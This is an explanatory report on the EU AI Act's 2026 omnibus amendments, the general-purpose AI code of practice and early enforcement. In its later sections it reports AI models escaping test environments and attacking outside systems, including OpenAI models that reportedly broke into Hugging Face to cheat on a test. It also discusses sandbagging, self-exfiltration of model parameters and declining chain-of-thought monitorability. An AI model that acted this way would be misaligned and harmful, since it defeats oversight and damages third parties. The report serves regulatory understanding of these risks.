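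| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI) | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
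| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change | No change |

### Why the start date became fixed

Under the Commission's proposal, the start of the high-risk duties would depend on when the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would apply six months after that decision to systems in sensitive uses, such as CV sorting, and 12 months after it to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the duties would start on the latest dates in the table.

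If the Commission had made its decision on 1 October 2026, for example, the duties would have started on 1 April 2027 for sensitive uses and on 1 October 2027 for products. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected the start date for sensitive uses, because the duties would have started on the latest permitted date.

Harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself, could all count as support under the mechanism. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the rules applying without a complete set of harmonised standards, although the mechanism is often described as tying the rules to them. The proposal did not define what support would be "adequate".

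The Parliament and the Council kept the two latest dates and removed the mechanism without giving a specific reason for removing it. In recital 40 they justified the delay itself with the same arguments about late standards and authorities, and asked the Commission to have its guidance and other support ready in time "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays".

Legal certainty is a good argument for fixed dates. A manufacturer planning a new medical device needs to know which rules will apply when it goes on sale, and a Commission decision could have changed those rules with a year's notice. Letting the Commission trigger the start date would also have encouraged companies and campaigners to lobby it over the timing. Poland's Dariusz Standerski warned in 2025 that a start date tied to standards might never come. The Commission addressed that danger by setting the latest dates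 on which the rules could start, but it left uncertain whether they would start earlier.

The drawback of fixed dates is that the high-risk duties cannot start early if the standards are ready sooner. Companies received the longest delay the Commission had proposed. For sensitive uses, the delay was 16 months, four more than France and Germany had asked for the day before the Commission published its proposal. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will start anyway unless the EU changes the law again.

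### Systems that the delay may exempt

For some high-risk systems, the delay works more like an exemption. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The omnibus moved that date from 2 August 2026 to the new start date of the high-risk duties, so companies have more time to launch systems that qualify for the exemption.

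A company that first sells a CV-sorting program in the EU in November 2027 can go on selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 must meet all of those duties from the start. Under Recital 39, placing one unit on the market before the cut-off is enough for later units of the same type and model to get the same treatment.

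A system launched before December 2027 becomes subject to the full duties if it changes significantly, and companies update software often. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a company that sells only to private employers has a reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. The Commission's proposal had the same effect, so neither the Parliament nor the Council added this concession.

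### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output so that people can detect AI-generated text, images, audio and video. This was the most immediate postponement for companies such as OpenAI and Google, because the rule covers general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots.

The Commission proposed a transitional period of six months for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. The Parliament and the Council shortened it to four months, so it ended on 2 December 2026. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had no transitional period. The delay did not apply to the rest of Article 50, which includes duties to tell people they are talking to a machine and to disclose deepfakes.

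### Other changes to the Commission's plan

The Parliament and the Council also restored some of the duties that the Commission wanted to remove. The Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission proposed to drop this duty and have governments and the Commission encourage training instead. The adopted law still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

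They also kept the registration duty that had been at risk since the leaked draft. A company with a system in one of the sensitive areas must still enter it in the EU database, even if the company concludes that it isn't high-risk. The company has to provide slightly less information than before.

Lawmakers loosened the Act's rules for machinery further than the Commission had proposed. They removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers asked for a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, so the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

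### What happened to general-purpose AI models

The omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the definition of a systemic-risk model, the compute threshold and the providers' duties. It amends the Act article by article, and point 20 amends Article 50 while point 21 amends Article 56. The marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the international law firm Osborne Clarke, also shows Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, with the threshold still at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's proposal had not amended them either.

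The omnibus also did not change the later parts of the Act that set the enforcement powers, fines and dates for general-purpose models. Changes to those parts could have weakened the duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Change in the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 and 52 | Which models pose systemic risk | None |
| Articles 53 to 55 | Providers' duties | None |
| Article 56 | Codes of practice | New rules on assessing and approving codes |
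| Articles 88 to 94 | Commission's powers over models and their providers | None |
| Article 101 | Fines for providers of models | None |
| Article 111(3) | Deadline for models from before August 2025 | None |
| Article 113(b) | Start of the duties | None |

In Article 111, the lawmakers rewrote paragraph 2, on older high-risk systems, and added paragraph 4, on marking AI-generated content. They did not change paragraph 3, which gives older general-purpose models until 2 August 2027 to comply. In Article 113, they similarly kept the date for general-purpose models while replacing the dates before and after it.

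The omnibus also preserved the Commission's power to change the compute threshold, so the Commission can still raise it without a new law. Lawmakers rewrote Article 97, which lists the Commission's powers to amend details of the Act, to add new powers, but they kept this one. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

Two amendments elsewhere in the Act do affect companies that develop models, and one helps them. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, but the new Article 4a lets developers of any AI model use it to find and correct bias. They may do so only where it is "strictly necessary" and under safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. The Commission had proposed a looser test, "necessary and proportionate".

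The other amendment tightens the rules. A company that supplies an AI model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The omnibus lets authorities enforce this duty with fines. Like the other high-risk duties, it will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### The Commission's lost power over the code

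The omnibus changed only one provision in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6). It deleted the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a type of binding decision on which national governments' representatives vote, and to "give it a general validity within the Union". The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion.

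The Commission had asked for the change but made a drafting mistake. It wrote in the explanatory part of its proposal that the power would be removed, but its amendment replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), and the power was in the second. Read literally, the proposal would have left the power in place. The adopted law replaces the whole paragraph.

In recital 41, the lawmakers explained that the Commission should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. They reasoned that codes of practice do not need such formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. This argument is reasonable if approval only endorsed a voluntary document. It is less convincing if general validity meant more than endorsement, because the Commission could then have changed a code's limited effect by approving it.

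The Act never defined "general validity". On a broad reading, the Commission could have used it to extend the code to companies that had not signed, such as Meta. On a narrow reading, it meant only that authorities throughout the EU would accept the code as a way to show compliance. The GDPR supports the narrow reading, since it uses the same phrase for voluntary codes of conduct. A company facing a compulsory code would have made this argument in court.

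For companies that refuse to sign, the omnibus therefore removed a threat of uncertain strength but left their duties as they were.

The deletion also left an inconsistency in the Act. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not follow an "approved code of practice", although the Commission can no longer approve one in the old sense. Somebody could argue that no approved code exists, so even signatories have to prove compliance by other means. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because both articles also let providers rely on codes of practice without mentioning approval. Lawmakers also tried to prevent it in recital 41, which says that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), on company representatives, but evidently should cite Article 55(2).

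The Commission has another way to bind every provider, including those that did not sign the code, and the omnibus did not change it. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither condition is currently met, because the code was finished on time and the Commission found it adequate.

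The condition about adequacy may still matter, because Article 56(9) does not clearly limit it to August 2025 and Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. If the Commission concluded in a few years that the code no longer worked, it could argue that Article 56(9) allowed it to replace the code with binding rules. The lost power was simpler to use, since it let the Commission build on a working code instead of waiting for one to fail.

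### The AI Office's wider authority

The omnibus made the AI Office, which was already responsible for general-purpose models, the only authority that enforces the Act for many AI systems. Under Article 75, these now include systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also include AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, or that qualify as such a platform or search engine themselves.

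In the Commission's version, the model and the system had to come from the same provider. A corporate group might have avoided the AI Office's supervision by developing the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The Parliament and the Council closed this gap by including providers that belong to the same group.

Some systems stay with national authorities even though they are built on a company's own model. The Commission had proposed this for products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Parliament and the Council added three more exceptions:

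- critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- the administration of justice

National authorities also remain responsible for most companies that only use these systems, and for systems built on another company's model. For example, a recruitment firm that used another company's model to build a tool for ranking applicants would still answer to its national authority.

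The Commission had wanted to define the AI Office's powers over these systems later, in an implementing act. The lawmakers wrote them into the Act instead, along with limits and rights of defence. The AI Office can now:

- request information informally or demand it by a formal decision
- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms
- order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and preserve documents
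- make a company's promises to comply legally binding
- impose fines, and penalties for each day that a company fails to cooperate or comply

The daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. A company may decline an informal request, but it can be fined if it answers with misleading information. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check whether the AI Office's plans are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision.

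These powers apply to systems. For models, the Commission still relies on Articles 88 to 94, which let it demand documents and evaluate a model but do not provide for searches of a company's offices. Evidence from an inspection of a chatbot could probably still be used in a case about the model behind it, though a company might challenge this. The AI Office may use what it collects about a system "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the duties on systemic-risk models are part of the same regulation.

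The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so for now the AI Office can use its new powers over AI systems mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

The Commission estimated in its proposal that the additional work would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The lawmakers added a requirement to give the AI Office "adequate resources", and called in recital 29 for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. These passages strengthen the AI Office's case for more staff, but neither gives a number, and both leave the decision to the EU's normal budget process.

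### Two new bans

The Parliament and the Council added two bans to Article 5, which lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits, though the Commission had not proposed any new bans. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

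A provider breaks the rules if it markets a system for either purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using its system and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The second test matters most to providers of general image generators, who do not intend them for abuse. They must have state-of-the-art safeguards, such as training the system to refuse requests for such material, filtering its output and detecting misuse, and must respond when somebody gets around the safeguards. A user breaks the rules only by using a system in order to create the material.

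In recital 13, the lawmakers wrote that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate work such as criminal investigations and red-teaming (adversarial testing). This protection depends on national law recognising the testers' right to produce such material.

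## Which systemic-risk duties survived?

All five main duties on providers of systemic-risk models survived. The omnibus changed none of them, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The code of practice slightly narrowed two of them for companies that rely on it and made the others more specific.

| Duty | Did the law change? | Did the final code narrow it? | Enforceable from |
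|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | No | No, the code has no measure on it | 2 August 2026 |
| Evaluate the model (Article 55) | No | No, the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 August 2026 |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | No | Partly, since only four risks always get a full assessment | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | No | No, the code adds deadlines in days | 2 August 2026 |
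| Protect the model against attack and theft (Article 55) | No | Partly, since some weaker models are exempt | 2 August 2026 |

The column on the code compares the code's final text with the Act, not with earlier drafts. The dates apply to models released since 2 August 2025. Older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The code exempts a model from its cybersecurity measures if anybody can download a more capable one. Article 55 has no such exemption. The likely reason for the exemption is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The exemption will cover more models as downloadable ones improve, so a company could eventually stop following the code's security measures for a model it once guarded closely.

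A signatory that uses this exemption must still satisfy Article 55 itself, so the AI Office could find its protection inadequate.

### The safety framework

The European Commission's final Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, which cover a model's whole life. A signatory starts by writing its safety framework, which must set out:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training compute
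- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk
- when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model

The forecast is the most unusual item because it gives the AI Office early warning of more dangerous models. A company may give it as a range of dates or as probabilities, and may use forecasts made jointly with other providers.

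The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

The drafters also described a management structure that counts as sufficient. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage them. Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how well they do this.

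### The four risks

Signatories must assess four risks for every systemic-risk model.

| Risk | What the company has to assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether the model makes such weapons much easier to develop, obtain or use, or makes attacks or accidents much worse |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
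| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables people to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

A company may conclude that a model poses no other systemic risks, but it cannot rule out these four in the same way.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It collects evidence from outside the model, such as research papers, incident records and interviews with experts, and then tests the model. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

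The rules on testing are more demanding. Testers have to bring out everything the model can do, matching the skills and tools of the people who might misuse it. If criminals could fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking software, only questioning the standard version is not enough. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs worse on purpose during a test, and include some open-ended testing, since fixed tests can miss unexpected abilities.

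### Accepting the risk and adding safeguards

The company compares its results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and safeguards can fail.

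A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company chooses its own safety measures. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, filter the model's answers, train the model to refuse certain requests or at first give access only to vetted users. The measures must withstand attempts to get round them and suit how the company releases the model. A filter on the company's own servers, for example, has no effect when users download the model and run it themselves.

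The security measures are more specific. They include encryption, multi-factor authentication, background checks on staff with access to the model's parameters, and a register of every device that stores them. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The drafters counted AI models among the possible insider threats, so companies must also take precautions against a model copying out its own parameters or sabotaging the training of another.

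### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Before release, both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, and they may not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The drafters did not explain how the independence rule applies to an evaluator that earns much of its income from testing one company's models. They considered at least 20 business days suitable for testing most risks.

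Besides the exception for companies that find no qualified evaluators, a company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
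3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The weakness is that a model released before 10 July 2025, when the code came out, can serve as a reference model without having gone through the code's risk assessment, provided that the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exception is of little use for a company's most capable new model, because that model will normally beat the old one on the benchmarks. It mostly helps with smaller and cheaper models.

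### The model report

The company reports on each model to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. It must also include:

- the results of its tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators
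- a description of its safeguards and their limitations
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples let the AI Office see how the model behaved instead of relying only on the company's summary. It can request more.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore does not approve models in advance, and it may not see the evidence until people are already using the model.

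### Deadlines for serious incidents

The code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

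The deadlines run from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A company could in theory delay its reports by not looking for incidents. To prevent this, signatories must check sources such as news coverage, police reports and social media, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents.

While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

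The deadlines do not apply to near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. After a near miss, the company may have to revise its model report and share it with the AI Office, but only if the event seriously weakens its reasons for considering the model safe. The AI Office could therefore learn late, or not at all, about an event that revealed a dangerous ability without causing harm.

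### One model from training to incident

Suppose Company C, a Canadian company that has signed the code, decides on 4 January 2027 to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It estimates the training compute at 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

Company C already knows that the model will exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Waiting until the run passes the threshold would be too late. With 10,000 H100 chips, the run lasts from 1 February to 26 April and passes the threshold in late February.

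| Deadline | What Company C must do | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Notify the Commission, with its compute estimate | Act: two weeks after it knows the threshold will be met |
| 15 February 2027 | Approve its safety framework | Code: four weeks after notification |
| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office the framework | Code: five business days after approval |
| 5 July 2027 (release) | Send the model report and have its Article 53 documents and EU representative in place | Act and code |
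| 8 September 2027 | Send an initial incident report | Code: two days after learning of its model's involvement |
| 6 October 2027 | Send an updated incident report | Code: four weeks after the initial report |
| 14 December 2027 | Send a final incident report | Code: 60 days after resolving the incident |
| 5 January 2028 | Update the model report | Code: six months after release |
| 5 July 2028 | Review the framework | Code: 12 months after release |

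In its framework, Company C has promised a quick round of tests for every 10^25 FLOP of training, or about one every 23 days. The second round shows that the model has become much better at finding software flaws, so the company plans a more thorough cyber test and prepares safeguards while training continues.

The provider also starts looking for outside evaluators early, with a public call that runs for 20 business days from 8 February. It finds qualified evaluators for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It can still release the model, but must treat the missing outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges manipulation risk.

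The full assessment takes place in May and June. In the cyber tests, the model exceeds the level that Company C accepts without safeguards, so the company blocks requests for help with attacks and reserves the unrestricted version for vetted security firms. It then repeats the assessment, finds the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model in the EU on 5 July. It also publishes summaries of its framework and model report if they are needed to deal with the risks.

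On 6 September, Company C learns that attackers used its model to write software that destroyed the control equipment of a regional power grid. Because this is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the AI Office must have the initial report by 8 September. The company reports what it knows about the harm, what led to it, the model's role and its own response. If the attackers had only stolen customer data, the report would have been due by 11 September, even though that is a Saturday, because the code counts calendar days for this deadline.

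Company C finds out how the attackers bypassed its safeguards and closes the gap by 15 October. It then has 60 days to submit the final report. Because the incident casts doubt on its reasons for releasing the model, it must also revise the model report within a reasonable time, without waiting for the regular January update.

### How much was new to companies?

The comparison by Stelling and colleagues suggests that a leading AI company already did, or had promised to do, much of what Company C does in this example. But they used the code's third draft, so they did not cover later additions such as the six-monthly updates. They also relied on companies' published commitments, which do not show whether the companies kept them.

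METR's safety framework template and OpenAI's July 2026 account of its practices also suggest a large overlap, though OpenAI was assessing itself.

Three parts of the code probably require more than most companies did before. The largest change is that a company must explain its decisions to a regulator, with unredacted documents and fixed deadlines. A signatory that changes its framework has to tell the AI Office how and why, whereas a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

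Outside evaluation is also difficult for many companies, as participants warned during the drafting. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) still described rigorous outside assessment of leading companies as a goal. They came from more than 20 organisations, including the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

The code's standard also rises over time, because signatories often have to match the state of the art. The drafters defined this as going beyond "best practice", the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best, so doing what competitors do may not be enough. CSET nonetheless described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice, which might also shape expectations outside the EU. Both descriptions can be right, because the required steps are fixed while the quality of the tests has to keep improving.

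The code probably requires moderate extra work from companies that already had a serious safety programme, and much more from those that did not.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Companies set their own limits on risk. Suppose tests show that Company C's model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory step from 10% to 25%. Company C has set its limit at 35%, with a safety margin of five percentage points, so it accepts the risk. A competitor with a limit of 20% would have to add safeguards to the same model or hold it back. Both companies could be following the code if they had given good reasons for their limits.

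There are good arguments for leaving this decision to companies. Scientists do not agree on how to measure most of these risks, any figure the drafters chose in 2025 might soon have been outdated, and each company knows its own model best. The drafters limited companies' freedom by requiring a safety margin, a written justification and, usually, outside tests.

Neither the code nor Article 55 sets an official safety limit. A regulator would not normally let an aircraft manufacturer decide how often its planes may crash, but here the company decides how much risk is acceptable, even though it earns money from releasing the model.

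The AI Office could challenge a limit it considered too generous, but the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern", according to the text of the Act marked up by Osborne Clarke. It can order a provider to comply with Article 53 without such an evaluation. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, but it is less likely to take such a drastic step over a disagreement about limits. The AI Office would therefore need enough technical staff to test the most advanced models.

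### Models that a company keeps for itself

The duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, but the Commission expects a company that will release a model to manage its risks from the start of the main training run. If a company never releases a model and uses it only for its own research, the duties probably do not apply, however capable the model is.

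Under the code, the AI Office gets some indirect information about models that a company never sells. In its report on a released model, the company must describe how it uses that model to develop or test others and, in general terms, how its more advanced models may differ. It does not have to file a separate report on a model it never sells, even though loss of control or theft could happen inside the company.

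### Will the compute threshold last?

A fixed compute threshold catches fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model as capable as Company C's would need 3.6×10^25 FLOP in 2027, 1.2×10^25 in 2028 and 4×10^24 in 2029. The 2029 model would be below the 10^25 threshold but just as capable of helping an attacker.

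The legislators foresaw this problem, and in Article 51 they named algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for the Commission to adjust the threshold.

Under the Act, a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models belongs in the systemic-risk class even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the Commission. The provider has to recognise this itself, which is harder than checking whether training exceeded the compute threshold, because two companies may honestly disagree about whether a model matches the best.

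The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. This could bring a popular model that needed little compute under the systemic-risk rules, but only after it was already in wide use.

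These alternatives work less well for a model that is dangerous but no longer among the most advanced. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the time, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2027 would be just as dangerous in 2029, but by then it might be far behind the best models. If its training also used less than 10^25 FLOP, its provider might have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model.

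Lowering the threshold would bring in many weaker models. Raising it would focus the rules on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues suggested, but would let more models of this kind escape. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to the test without a new law, although the Parliament or the Council can block this within three months. Direct tests of dangerous abilities would address the problem better than a different compute threshold, but the Commission would have to keep them up to date.

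## Are the surviving duties being enforced?

The Commission has started to enforce the surviving duties, but by 6 December 2026 it had only asked companies for information. It had announced no evaluation of a model, no order to a provider and no fine. It may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

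### The Commission's powers and their order

The powers that began on 2 August 2026 range from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies | Requests from 24 August |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | None announced |
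| Require safeguards (Article 93) | If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | None announced |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the provider has had a chance to reply | None announced |

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

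According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's answers were insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risks themselves, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, made up of representatives of the EU's governments.

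*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show how the evaluators are testing the model.

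The European Commission's *Article 93*, on corrective measures, requires a previous evaluation only for an order to add safeguards. Before any order, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by making commitments.

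The Commission does not have to use its enforcement powers in sequence, although Christoph described them as designed to escalate that way. It can investigate systemic risks in a model without first asking for documents, and it can fine a provider for breaking Article 55 without evaluating its model. It can also fine a company for refusing to answer a request or give access. The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the same limit, 3% of turnover, for every kind of breach, although Christoph gave a lower maximum of 1% for these refusals.

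To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission can close the case without a fine, and reopen it later if, for example, the company's information turns out to be misleading.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The Commission wrote this power into the implementing regulation, but the Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not mention it. A company that received such an order could therefore argue that the Commission had exceeded its authority, though the Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict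 a model.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. He had found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but he took the requests to mean that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or complied in another way.

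The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview and said some providers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two October speeches in which Virkkunen gave more detail. She said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered model security, including whether companies run the models in environments they cannot escape from, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Mätzler's account suggests that the requests went to a wider group, since only some recipients received the Article 55 questions.

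Three weeks is a quick start, though in this case something had already gone wrong. Christoph had argued in May that early requests would show whether the AI Office meant to supervise companies routinely or wait until something went wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026) wrote in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did it to cheat on the test, and called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic later said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

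OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Benifei's complaint does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. OpenAI has signed the code, which allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. A company could publish a blog post on the third day and still report on time on the fifth. OpenAI may also have had no duty to report, if the Act does not cover tests on unreleased models.

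The Commission's questions became more specific over the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, dates the requests to 9 October or earlier.

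By late November the Commission had asked both companies for additional information, according to Uuk. It wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The code gives outside evaluators access to a released model's chain of thought, but they will learn less from it if newer models write out less of their reasoning, or if that reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what the models do.

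On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

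### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The companies' strongest defence is the exemption in Article 2(8) for research and testing before release, since both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin said the Act doesn't cover testing because of this exemption. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

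The wording of Article 55 supports the Commission. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use, and the mention of development would mean little if the Act did not cover anything before release.

The two articles can be reconciled. On the most natural reading, a company takes on the duties only when it places a model on the EU market, but its risk assessment must then take account of what happened during development. Suppose a model escapes from a test in March and the company releases it in the EU in June. The escape may not be a breach, but releasing the model without investigating the escape and fixing its causes probably would be. If the company scraps the model instead, it probably has no duties under Article 55, even though the victim of the attack has suffered the same harm.

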